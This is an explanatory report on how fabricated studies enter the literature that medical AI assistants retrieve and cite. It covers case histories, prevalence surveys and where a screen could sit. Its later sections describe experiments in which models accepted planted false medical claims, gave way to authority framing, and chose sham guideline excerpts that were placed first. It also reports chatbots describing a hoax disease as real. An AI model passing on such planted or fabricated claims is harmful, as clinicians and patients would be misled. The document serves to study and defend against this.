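# Screening for fabricated studies in medical AI assistants that retrieve and cite literature

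## How medical AI assistants find studies, and where a screen could sit

Medical AI assistants use language models to answer health questions by retrieving published literature and citing it. Clinicians use them to look up drug doses, interactions, treatment options and guidelines. By July 2026, about 915,000 licensed clinicians in the United States were using OpenEvidence, one of these tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*.

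The literature that medical AI assistants draw on includes fabricated studies, which are published reports of research that did not take place or that used partly or wholly invented data. Some come from individual researchers, and others from paper mills, businesses that produce and sell fake or low-quality papers. When an assistant cites a fabricated study, the clinician sees a real title in a real journal, with a working link.

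Systematic reviewers were the first to face the problem of fabricated studies. In a systematic review, they try to find all the studies on a question, and they often pool the results statistically in a meta-analysis. They usually give the most weight to randomised controlled trials ("trials" for short), which assign participants to treatments by chance. Reviewers have developed trustworthiness checks, which are questions for judging whether a study report describes real research with real data. They also use statistical tests to detect invented numbers, and they consult records of retractions, the notices in which journals tell readers to stop relying on a paper. Whether these defences would work inside an assistant depends first on how the assistant picks its studies.

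### From a question to a cited answer

Most assistants rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. The developer builds the collection, or index, before users ask questions, and so decides what the assistant can retrieve. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 35 published medical RAG studies and assembled a typical pipeline from them. The pipeline's index held 23.9 million articles from PubMed, the main public database of biomedical papers, along with 18 textbooks, a clinical reference work, Wikipedia, and guidelines from nine organisations.

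The user's question then becomes a search, and the software ranks documents against it. Keyword methods score a document by the words it shares with the question. Similarity methods turn the question and each document into lists of numbers and rank documents by how close the lists lie, so that a paper on "myocardial infarction" can match a question about heart attacks. Many systems combine the two. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, used a common rule for doing so, reciprocal rank fusion. A document at position r₁ in the keyword list and r₂ in the similarity list receives the score

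1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂).

A paper ranked third on both lists scores 1/63 + 1/63, or about 0.0317. A paper ranked first on one list and tenth on the other scores slightly lower, at 1/61 + 1/70, or about 0.0307. Each rank comes from comparing one text with another, so the score cannot take into account how the authors obtained their data.

The best-ranked documents go into the model's prompt along with the question. Nourbakhsh and colleagues included five documents, and Kim and colleagues included sixteen passages. The model is instructed to cite sources, and it writes its answer from this material and from what it learned in training.

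Newer tools run the cycle several times. *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries* (Tay, 2025), by a librarian at Singapore Management University, follows one "Deep Search" by Consensus, an academic search tool with a medical mode. The software ran 20 searches, which returned 1,004 hits, and found 43 more papers by following citations. It dropped 333 that were duplicates or had no abstract and another 141 for low relevance, then picked the top 50 of the remaining 573 for its report. A fabricated paper with an abstract on the right topic would have passed every one of these steps.

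### What the ranking rewards

All these systems rank studies primarily by relevance to the question, and some commercial tools add proxies for quality. Consensus re-ranks the top 1,500 results of its search by match, citation count, recency and journal reputation. Its medical mode searches only about 8 million documents, made up of papers from 1,000 leading medical journals and some 50,000 clinical guidelines. Keenious, a search tool for researchers, says it uses a similar mix of citations, recency and venue. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, collected all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in reply to 150 prompts and found that most were recent and high-impact.

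A fabricated trial can score well on each of these signals. It can match a question about its drug and disease as closely as a genuine trial. A recent paper has had the least time to attract scrutiny, and citations gathered before anyone doubted a paper still count in its favour. Journal standing probably helps somewhat, since a list of 1,000 journals excludes the obscure ones where paper mills can publish most easily. However, Tay (2025), in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*, points out that even the most rigorous journals publish weak and retracted studies. Consensus bases its "rigorous journal" label on SciScore, software that checks for reported features such as randomisation, blinding and sample-size calculations, all of which an author can report for an invented trial.

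The same gap appears where a tool grades evidence openly. In July 2026 OpenEvidence introduced EvidenceGrade, which grades the evidence behind an answer from A to D. The company adapted it from GRADE, the framework most guideline groups use to rate certainty. According to Fierce Healthcare, the model weighs strength of study design, consistency and precision across sources, and how directly the evidence applies to the question. Randomised trials can earn an A. Of these criteria, only consistency is likely to count against a fabricated trial, and only if the invented result disagrees with the rest of the literature.

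### Where the pipeline fails

Kim and colleagues' experiment on their pipeline provides the most detailed evidence on what goes wrong between question and answer. They used 100 real patient questions and 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, answered each question with and without retrieval, which gave 800 answers. The team broke the expert answers into 1,924 "must-have" statements, each a single fact that an adequate reply needs. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 annotations, judging which passages supported which statements, which passages the models cited, and whether the answers were factual and complete.

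Retrieval was the first weak point. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages supported any must-have statement, and for 31% of the questions none did. The models also selected poorly from what they retrieved, and fewer than half of the retrieved passages they cited were relevant (41.3% for GPT-4o, 43.0% for Llama). Retrieval lowered the share of GPT-4o's answers without a factual error from 68.0% to 62.0%. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama received passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and used them in its reply.

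Both models are old, but a newer one had the same problem. On 1,278 published clinical cases, the standard pipeline lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.0 percentage points. Rewriting the queries and filtering out irrelevant passages recovered most of the loss. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested five open-weight models and found that retrieval usually changed scores by only one or two points. They concluded that the models make weak use of the retrieved passages. A model that answers mostly from memory may be harder to mislead with a single bad paper, but it can still cite the paper as support.

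Kim and colleagues measured relevance and agreement with medical knowledge, but their experts did not judge whether the studies behind the passages had taken place. Under the scoring rules, a passage from a fabricated trial would have counted as relevant and correctly cited if the trial's conclusion matched the expert answer. The experiment also covered only pipelines that search once per question and left out commercial systems such as OpenEvidence.

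### Four different faults

Discussions of unreliable citations tend to run together four faults that need different remedies.

A fabricated reference is a citation to a paper that does not exist. General chatbots still produce them. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* counted 195 among 2,736 references, or 7.13%. Tools built around retrieval can largely solve this problem, because ordinary software can match every citation against the index before the user sees it. Lotan and colleagues could not confirm any fabricated references among OpenEvidence's 4,979. Retrieval without such a check does not guarantee that references are real. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's matched no retrieved passage. The team looked up a subset of these and could not verify the existence of 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's.

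A misreported paper is real but does not show what the answer attributes to it. A GPT-4o answer gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used that dose to measure how the body handles the drug. The study had not examined the safety of different doses. To catch this kind of error, a person or a program has to read the paper and check the claim against it. Consensus acknowledges that its safeguards against "misread sources" are imperfect.

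A retracted paper is real, and the assistant's answer may report it accurately, but its journal has since told readers not to rely on it. Journals retract papers for honest error as well as for misconduct. They can also publish an expression of concern, a weaker notice that doubts about a paper are being investigated. In principle, checking citations against a list of retractions catches retracted papers.

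The remaining fault is a real, unretracted paper with invented data. It passes the existence check and, if the model summarises it accurately, a comparison of claim with source. A retraction lookup finds nothing because no journal has issued a notice. An assistant with none of the other three faults would therefore still pass the invented result on to the clinician. Trustworthiness checks and statistical tests address this fault, but there is less evidence about assistants for it than for the other three.

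The field's terms do not distinguish whether an article exists from whether its data are real. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* classed a reference as "fabricated" if the reviewers could not retrieve the article, and classed all 47 of OpenEvidence's references as "verifiable". That is good evidence that the articles exist, but it is not evidence about whether their authors collected the data.

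### Problematic studies and the limits of risk-of-bias assessment

Reviewers can seldom prove that a study is fabricated, so they work with a wider category. In 2021 Cochrane, the international non-profit network whose systematic reviews inform many clinical guidelines, adopted a policy on "problematic studies". It defines these as any studies, published or not, that raise "serious questions about the trustworthiness of the data or findings", whether or not a journal has retracted them. The cause can be an honest mistake. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2024), in *A survey of experts to identify methods to detect problematic studies*, give the example of a team that accidentally swaps the codes for drug and placebo. Because the definition depends on whether a study raises doubts, it can include a genuine study that looks odd, and it excludes a skilful fabrication until someone questions it.

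Cochrane's editorial *When beauty is but skin deep* (2021) describes the policy, which sets out what review authors and editors should do when a journal has retracted a study or published an expression of concern, and when they distrust a study's data but there is no such notice. The editorial acknowledges that the policy lacked a validated method for deciding which studies to distrust.

The usual appraisal of studies does not fill that gap. Reviewers routinely assess risk of bias, meaning how far a study's design or conduct may distort its result. They do this largely by reading the report to see whether the investigators allocated treatments at random, whether participants knew which treatment they had, and how many dropped out. This assumes that the report is truthful. Someone who invents a trial can describe flawless randomisation as easily as someone who carried it out, and Wilkinson,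 Heal and colleagues (2024) observe in *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)* that many problematic studies do describe sound methods. *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks* (2024) applied a long list of checks to 95 trials from 50 Cochrane reviews and found no relationship between concerns about authenticity and ratings for risk of bias or GRADE certainty. A weak relationship could have gone unnoticed in 95 trials, but a strong one would probably have shown. An assistant that learns to appraise studies as expert reviewers traditionally do will therefore have the same difficulty detecting fabricated trials.

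### Where a screen could sit, and what it could do

A developer could screen for fabricated studies at four points in the pipeline: when building the index, when ranking documents, while the model writes the answer, or after the answer is finished.

Screening the index lets the developer run slow checks, even with human help, before anyone asks a question, and every later answer benefits. But there are tens of millions of papers to examine, and new retractions arrive constantly. Many trustworthiness checks also need the full report, while Consensus, for example, works from titles and abstracts for most paywalled papers. Some checks need individual participant data, the row-by-row dataset behind the summary tables, which authors often do not share. Outsiders also cannot easily tell what screening a developer has done. According to Quinnipiac University's library guide, users do not know whether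 OpenEvidence's collection contains retracted or paper-mill papers.

A trust score could be added to citations and recency as a ranking signal, or a filter could sit between the ranking and the model. Kim and colleagues built a filter for relevance by training a small language model on 3,200 pairs of questions and passages labelled by experts. It accepted or rejected each of the top 256 passages. The filter helped, but on new cases 36.3% of the passages that the answering model cited were still irrelevant. Filtering for authenticity would be harder, because experts can judge a passage's relevance by reading it beside the question but can rarely tell that way whether a trial took place.

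While the model writes its answer, the software could flag a suspect passage and instruct the model to discount it or mention the doubt. This takes little extra work, but it depends on the model handling evidence more carefully than GPT-4o and Llama did when choosing what to cite.

A screen that checks the finished answer only has to examine the papers cited in it, about five per answer in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Only a screen at this stage can catch references that the model produced from memory, since these never passed through the index search or the ranking. However, the clinician has to wait while the check runs, and the assistant may have to write the answer again if a citation fails.

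Wherever it sits, a screen can exclude a study, rank it lower, or warn the reader. Cochrane both excludes retracted studies and warns readers about them. It tells review authors to list these studies as excluded, tags them in CENTRAL (its database of trials), and adds editorial notes to published reviews that already included them. For suspect studies that haven't been retracted, it recommends alerting the journal and encourages review authors to update the review and apply a tool such as INSPECT-SR, a structured set of trustworthiness checks.

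Excluding suspect studies from an assistant gives the strongest protection, but the clinician never learns that a wrongly rejected trial exists. According to the 2021 editorial, rejecting genuine studies could lead a review to false conclusions and harm the authors' reputations. Ranking a suspect study lower does less damage when the screen is wrong, but it does little good on a question with only a few studies, because the paper will reach the model anyway. A warning keeps the study visible but leaves a busy clinician to decide how much to trust it.

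The right choice depends on how often the screen errs. Three measures describe this. Sensitivity is the share of fabricated studies that the screen flags. Specificity is the share of genuine studies that it lets through. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged studies that are fabricated. It depends on the other two measures and on how common fabrication is among the papers screened. Calculating any of the three requires knowing which studies are fabricated, but Wilkinson and colleagues state that no gold-standard test exists. Evaluations therefore have to use a substitute, such as retraction or expert judgement, and a screen that agrees perfectly with the substitute may still miss fabricated studies that nobody has suspected.

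## Case histories and surveys: how fabricated studies spread and how common they are

Most suspect studies are discovered because one reader notices something odd and investigates. Two cases, one involving a real drug and the other an invented disease, have enough dated records to show how a false study spreads and when a check could have stopped it.

### Ivermectin for COVID-19

In November 2020 Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and his colleagues posted a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, on Research Square. They described a randomised trial of ivermectin, a cheap antiparasitic drug, in 400 patients with COVID-19 and 200 of their contacts. They reported 2 deaths among the 200 patients on ivermectin and 24 among the 200 in the comparison group, a risk ratio of about 0.08, or 92% fewer deaths. Dexamethasone, the best-established treatment at the time, cut deaths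 by about a third in the patients it helped most.

Two teams soon included Elgazzar's trial in meta-analyses, both working from summary figures. In June 2021, Bryant and colleagues reported in the *American Journal of Therapeutics* that they had found 62% fewer deaths with ivermectin across 15 trials. In July, Hill and colleagues reported 56% fewer across 11 trials in *Open Forum Infectious Diseases*.

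Jack Lawrence, a master's student in London, read the preprint for a course assignment. He noticed that much of the introduction consisted of other people's sentences with some words swapped for synonyms. The dataset was on a file-sharing site behind a password, which he guessed. The preprint reported four deaths among comparison patients with mild or moderate illness, but the dataset contained none. About a third of the deaths in the dataset came before the stated start of recruitment. Nick Brown, a data analyst, then found at least 79 records that looked like copies of others. Research Square withdrew the preprint on 14 July 2021.

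Lawrence, Brown and three other researchers then examined more ivermectin trials. In October 2021 the BBC reported their finding that more than a third of 26 major trials had serious errors or signs of possible fraud. In one Lebanese dataset, the records of 11 patients appeared repeatedly.

Bryant and colleagues maintained that a benefit remained after they removed only Elgazzar's trial. Hill and colleagues retracted their meta-analysis and in 2022 published a new one, *Ivermectin for COVID-19*, which sorted the trials by quality. The trials at low risk of bias gave a risk ratio of 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.66), so the apparent benefit had disappeared. This comparison excludes weak trials as well as suspect ones, so fabrication cannot account for all of the change. TOGETHER, a trial of 1,358 outpatients in Brazil, also found no meaningful benefit.

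Some simple checks could have raised doubts before anyone pooled the data. Investigators are supposed to register a trial before recruiting anyone, but this trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.gov dates from December 2020, after the preprint was already public. Plagiarism software could have flagged the introduction on the day of posting. A retraction lookup would have found nothing until both meta-analyses were in print. Only the individual participant data revealed the copied records and the early deaths. In *The lesson of ivermectin* (2021), Lawrence and colleagues urged reviewers to request such data for every trial they pool.

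A suspect trial can also influence an assistant that never cites it. An assistant that retrieved either meta-analysis in July 2021 would have repeated a pooled result that depended partly on Elgazzar's figures. A screen would have missed the problem unless it also examined the trials included in the meta-analysis.

### Bixonimania

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition to see whether language models would repeat it. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 26 April, described a pink hue on the eyelids that affected roughly 1 in 90,000 people. *Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 6 May, was written up as a randomised trial in which blue light caused the condition.

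The team made the hoax obvious. The trial report describes its participants as "fifty made-up individuals" and credits the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

Chatbots were already describing bixonimania as real in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "intriguing and relatively rare", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Chatbots gave such answers to direct questions about bixonimania and also to questions that only described discoloured eyelids. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other explanations, and reached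 bixonimania only after the user had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

In April the trial preprint did not yet exist and the other preprint had been online for at most four days, so the blog posts may have been enough for the chatbots to pick it up. Developers take months to train and release a model, so answers this early probably came from live web search, which works much like the retrieval step in a medical assistant.

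On 27 November 2024, the peer-reviewed, open-access medical journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), which described 250 patients with dark circles under the eyes at a hospital in northern India. In a discussion of screen time, the paper called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited the trial preprint. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, though she did not describe a controlled comparison.

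In March 2026 ChatGPT told a *Nature* reporter that bixonimania was probably made up, then called it real a few days later, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. *Cureus* retracted Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2026) on 30 March, after *Nature* contacted the journal. The editor's *Retraction* notice cites three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision. The preprint server issued its own withdrawal notice for Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), a trial with fictional authors, on 10 April, 23 months after posting it.

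Anyone who read the trial's methods would have caught the hoax on the first day, as would a routine trustworthiness checklist. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* (Mol, Lai and colleagues, 2023) includes checks for a trial registration and a named ethics committee with a reference number. The preprint gives neither a registration number nor the name of the committee. Its numbers are also suspicious. Before the experiment began, the exposure group rated the pinkness of their eyelids at 7 out of 10 on average and the controls at 4, a gap that random allocation would almost never produce in groups of 50. The preprint gives a p-value of 0.52 for the difference in age, but the printed averages and standard deviations yield about 0.62.

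The *Cureus* paper would have been harder to catch. The preprint it cited was online, so software that checks whether references exist would have passed the citation. Someone had to read the preprint. An assistant restricted to peer-reviewed journals would have excluded both preprints, but it could have retrieved the *Cureus* paper for 16 months. A retraction lookup would have helped only after that. The retraction notice does not establish that the 250 patients were invented. The editor wrote only that the journal had lost confidence in the paper's "accuracy or provenance".

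No genuine research used the word "bixonimania", so every search for it led to the hoax. A fabricated trial of a common drug is harder to find because searches also return real trials. The chatbots in these reports were also general-purpose tools, whereas some medical assistants search only selected journals.

### What the cases leave out

Neither case shows how common fabricated studies are. Case histories have no denominator, and they over-represent careless work. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* (Mol, Bordewijk and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical discovery. During a review of iron treatments in pregnancy, researchers noticed that two trials with different treatments and different numbers of women shared 27 values in their baseline tables and 38 in their outcome tables. This comparison would have found nothing if someone had made up fresh numbers for the later trial.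 Estimating frequency requires examining every study in a defined set in the same way.

### Trials submitted to *Anaesthesia*

*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) is the closest thing to such a survey. John Carlisle, a consultant anaesthetist and an editor of *Anaesthesia*, assessed all 526 randomised trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. He read each manuscript, compared it with protocols and with the authors' other papers, and tested whether the groups' baseline averages were plausible. For 153 trials he also had a spreadsheet of individual participant data. He coloured cells to expose repeated values, plotted columns in their original order to find recurring sequences, and recalculated the published results.

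He looked for duplicated rows or columns, impossible values, wrong calculations and material copied from other papers. He called a trial a "zombie" if it contained so much false data that he thought a journal would have retracted it after publication.

| Trials | False data | "Zombie" |
|---|---|---|
| With participant data (153) | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without participant data (373) | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
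| All (526) | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

Later authors have overstated the 26%. Mol, Lai and colleagues describe it as the share of trials that were "entirely fabricated", but Carlisle's category is broader. He included trials whose authors he thought had compromised science "by lying or being incompetent", and a trial could qualify even if only part of its data was false. He gives no separate figure for wholly invented trials.

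The gap between the rows is partly due to how he chose which trials to request data for. Until March 2019 he asked only when a trial had raised suspicion, for example because its authors had submitted false data before, its text was copied or its results were not credible. He requested data for 16 of 314 trials in that period. From March 2019 the journal routinely asked for data from the countries that submitted the most trials, which it listed as Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, and it requested data for 137 of 212 trials. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, add that the journal requested data for every trial it had provisionally accepted.

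The 153 trials are therefore not a random sample. Carlisle found false data in 9 of 10 datasets from Egypt and 27 of 56 from China, but in 2 of 11 from Japan. He wondered whether his expectations had influenced these results, since he trusted authors less once they had sent him a zombie trial. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because most of the data he examined came from the routine requests, and a spreadsheet with thousands of cells can contain many more signs of fabrication than a paper with about five baseline variables.

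By these figures, roughly 8% to 26% of the journal's submissions were fatally flawed. The lower figure assumes that every trial without participant data was sound apart from the three he caught, and the higher one assumes that those trials were as bad as the ones with data. Both depend on his judgement, and he knew that he had missed cases. He spent more than 24 hours on the data behind one trial that the journal had already published, and he could see the copied blocks only after he sorted the 536 rows by age, height and weight.

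Bramley and colleagues re-examined 209 of the trials submitted after March 2019. They classed 62 (30%) as concerning and 35 (17%) as bad enough to warrant retraction. They used the findings of the journal's original investigations, so their study is not an independent replication. It is more useful as evidence about detection. Participant data were available for all 35 of the worst trials. Those trials all came from single centres and tended to have fewer authors, but the team could not otherwise reliably distinguish them from the rest. Investigators had registered 94% of them, compared with 93% of the others. Nearly all of them would therefore have passed a registration check that would have raised doubts about Elgazzar's trial and the bixonimania preprint.

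Carlisle also found that 24 of the trials with false data later appeared in print despite editors' doubts, 15 of them zombies. Three of the 24 appeared in *Anaesthesia* itself. For two of these, the editors had worked with the authors to correct errors they considered honest and fairly minor. The third was the trial with the copied blocks.

### References to papers that do not exist

A much larger audit looked instead for fabricated references. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who published it as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026, scanned 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical articles. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their software looked up the PubMed number attached to each reference and compared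 the title on record with the cited title. When the two did not match, the software filtered out likely false alarms and searched four databases for the cited title. It counted a reference as fabricated if none of them held the title, and as an ordinary error if the paper existed under another number.

Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose about tenfold, from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026 (up to 18 February). Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports a 12-fold increase, which is the rise in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The rise began in mid-2024, when papers written with the help of chatbots would have started to reach print. They note that paper mills and changes in what the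 archive indexes may also have contributed.

The software's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may be false alarms. Undercounting is probably the bigger problem. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the team excluded the 23% of references with no PubMed number. That group may include many fabricated references, because a paper that does not exist has no number of its own.

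The count does not measure fabricated studies, however accurate it is. Researchers can treat real patients, record genuine results and then use a chatbot that adds invented references. Someone who invents a trial can also make sure that every paper cited is real. The *Cureus* paper on dark circles could have passed this audit because the bixonimania preprint it cited existed. The share of studies with invented data could therefore be higher or lower than one in 277.

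The audit still matters for assistants because a tool can cite a real paper whose key claim rests on a nonexistent source, and checking the tool's own citations will not reveal this. Review articles, which an assistant might well prefer for a broad question, had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers. In one 2025 paper on a urological operation, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit. A cluster of fabricated references could be a useful warning sign about a paper, but 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, which may only mean careless use of a chatbot.

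### The growth of paper mills

The best-known recent estimate of paper-mill growth comes from Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*. They counted, by year of publication, the papers that investigators had flagged as likely paper-mill products. The number doubled about every 1.5 years, while the scientific literature as a whole doubled about every 15 years. At those rates, suspected paper-mill output grows tenfold in five years, while total output grows by about a quarter.

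The estimate covers only papers that someone had flagged, so it doesn't measure paper mills' share of the literature. The trend could overstate growth if investigators have become better at spotting recent paper-mill papers, or understate it if mills have become better at hiding them. Classifiers that detect paper-mill wording can scan whole fields, but they misclassify some papers, which makes their counts inexact. Paper mills also sell many kinds of papers besides clinical trials, so fabricated trials may not be increasing at the same rate as paper-mill output.

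### A range for prevalence

Published estimates of untrustworthy research range from a fraction of one per cent to nearly half. Retraction counts give the lowest figures. Cureus, for example, had retracted 227 of its 108,394 articles (0.2%) by the end of April 2026. That count includes retractions for any reason and excludes papers on which the journal had not acted. Mol, Lai and colleagues cite another low figure, that about 2% of researchers have been involved in misconduct, but one researcher can produce dozens of papers.

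The highest figures come from reviewers who applied trustworthiness checks to published trials. *Publishers' Response to Post-Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes two examples. Alfirevic and colleagues judged that 95 of 374 trials (25%) in Cochrane reviews on pregnancy and childbirth should be excluded. The team behind an international guideline on polycystic ovary syndrome excluded 45% of eligible trials. A trial can fail these checks because its authors registered it late or left questions unanswered, so the 45% in particular does not measure the rate of fabrication.

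Statistical surveys of published trials do not establish how common fabrication is. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, applied Carlisle's baseline test to 568 trials from all fields of medicine. In 26.2% of them, the groups were unusually alike or unusually different at the start, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The share fell to 20.6% when they allowed for authors confusing the standard deviation with the standard error, and to 9.2% when they assumed that the baseline variables within each trial were strongly correlated. The excess could therefore reflect fabrication, failed randomisation, reporting errors or the assumptions of the test.

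Results also differ by specialty. *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs*, by Levayer and colleagues, found no sign of widespread non-random allocation in spine surgery trials and suggested that readers could generally assume the trials were genuine. The reply, *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, objected that published data can reveal errors and improbable patterns, but only an investigation can establish whether fraud caused them. This objection also applies to surveys that report widespread fabrication.

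A defensible estimate is that about 3% to 25% of published randomised trials have data too false to use. The lower figure comes from Carlisle's cohort of 526 trials, in which 15 zombie trials were published. Even if every other trial had been published too, those 15 would make up 2.9% of the total, and the true share must be higher because journals do not publish every trial. The upper figure is close to both his 26% for trials with participant data and the 25% from the Cochrane pregnancy reviews. Most of these unusable trials probably contain wholly or partly invented data, but some result from disastrous honest mistakes.

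Both ends of the range could be wrong for a particular field. The lower estimate comes from one journal and one assessor, and specialties dominated by large multicentre trials may fall below it. The upper estimate comes from samples that investigators had reason to examine closely. More complete access to data would narrow the range. From June 2023 to February 2024, *Anaesthesia* requested participant data for every trial it sent to peer review, which removes the selection by country. But *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) was designed to measure how readily authors shared their data, not how many datasets were false.

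The share of an assistant's sources that is fabricated is even harder to estimate. Assistants also cite observational studies, laboratory work and reviews, and no survey described here examines these as Carlisle's examined trials. Some tools rank papers higher if they are recent or appear in prestigious journals, and these two preferences may shift the share in opposite directions. Carlisle's survey also ended in March 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT made it easy for anyone to write a plausible trial report.

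## Experiments that give invented medical claims to models and to doctors

Carlisle had to judge which trials contained false data. Researchers who write the false material themselves know which items are false, so they can count how often a language model or a doctor accepts them. If they also change one thing at a time, such as the order of two documents, they can show what causes the errors.

Most of these experiments, however, use false claims rather than fabricated studies. A doctor can tell from general medical knowledge that cold milk does not soothe a bleeding oesophagus. An invented trial may be harder to reject, because it may report that a plausible drug works moderately well, which a doctor cannot refute from general knowledge and which may even be correct. The experiments are easier in this respect than the task an assistant faces, but they are also harder in that a single false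 sentence lacks the numbers and registration details that a reader can check in a full trial report.

### False advice in notes, posts and case descriptions

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York published the largest experiment in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, according to a detailed summary, *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*. The school's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, puts the figures at nine models and more than a million prompts.

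The prompts were variations on a much smaller set of false claims. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of several real discharge notes, the summaries that hospitals write when patients leave. Physicians also picked 140 health myths from more than 760 posts on public forums and wrote 300 short clinical scenarios containing false information. The millions of runs therefore show precisely how the models handled these claims, but they do not widen the range of claims tested.

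*Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the models accepted about 32% of the false material overall. They accepted almost 47% of the false material in discharge notes and 9% of that in Reddit posts. *Don't Believe Everything Medical AI Tells You* (Bunch, 2026) reports that more than half of the models accepted advice to avoid citrus fruit before laboratory tests and to dissolve a laxative in hot water to "activate" its ingredients.

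The basic prompt included an instruction to look for incorrect or fabricated medical information, so the experiment comes close to testing the models as screens. These figures imply a sensitivity of about 68% overall and 53% for discharge notes. Specificity can't be calculated because, as the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* notes, all the prompts contained fabricated information. A model that objected to every recommendation would therefore have had a perfect score. One model appeared to accept almost nothing, but only because it declined to answer in the required format.

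Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between discharge notes and Reddit posts is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the two sets differed in content as well as style. The Reddit posts contained popular myths, and a model may have learned public corrections of these in training, whereas physicians made up the recommendations in the notes for the study. The models also accepted few of the false claims in the simulated scenarios, although these were clinical texts too. A cleaner test would put the same false sentence into a discharge note and a forum post.

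The study's other comparison isolates the effect of wording better. The team presented each claim again with ten kinds of faulty argument. Acceptance rose when the user claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed the recommendation, and when the prompt used a slippery-slope argument, which predicts a chain of bad consequences. It fell to about one in eight when the prompt appealed to the claim's popularity. The claim stayed the same, so the framing must have caused these changes. A published trial's marks of authority, such as the journal's name and the authors' hospital posts, might also raise acceptance, but the team did not test journal articles.

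Larger models generally did better. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o did best, though Bunch reports that it still accepted more than 10%. The worst model accepted 63.6%. Models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones. Size may explain part of that difference if the medical models were also smaller, but a developer cannot assume that a medical model will accept fewer false claims.

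### Choosing between a genuine and a sham guideline

*When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the situation inside an assistant, where a model has to decide which retrieved document to use. The team, which overlaps with the first, gave 21 models 500 physician-reviewed hospital cases. Each case came with a genuine guideline excerpt and a version the researchers had altered, and the model had to pick the more trustworthy one.

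The models picked the sham in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions. Guessing would have given 50%. Their choices depended heavily on the order of the two excerpts, which the researchers had randomised:

| Position of the sham | Decisions | Genuine version chosen |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5,287 | 36.7% |
| Second | 5,213 | 82.3% |

Overall, the models chose whichever excerpt came first 72.7% of the time, and GPT-4o-Mini did so 95.6% of the time. Some gave the order as their reason. Retrieval pipelines usually rank results by relevance, so a fabricated study that matches the question well could gain an advantage by coming first. The effect may be smaller when a model summarises several papers instead of choosing one.

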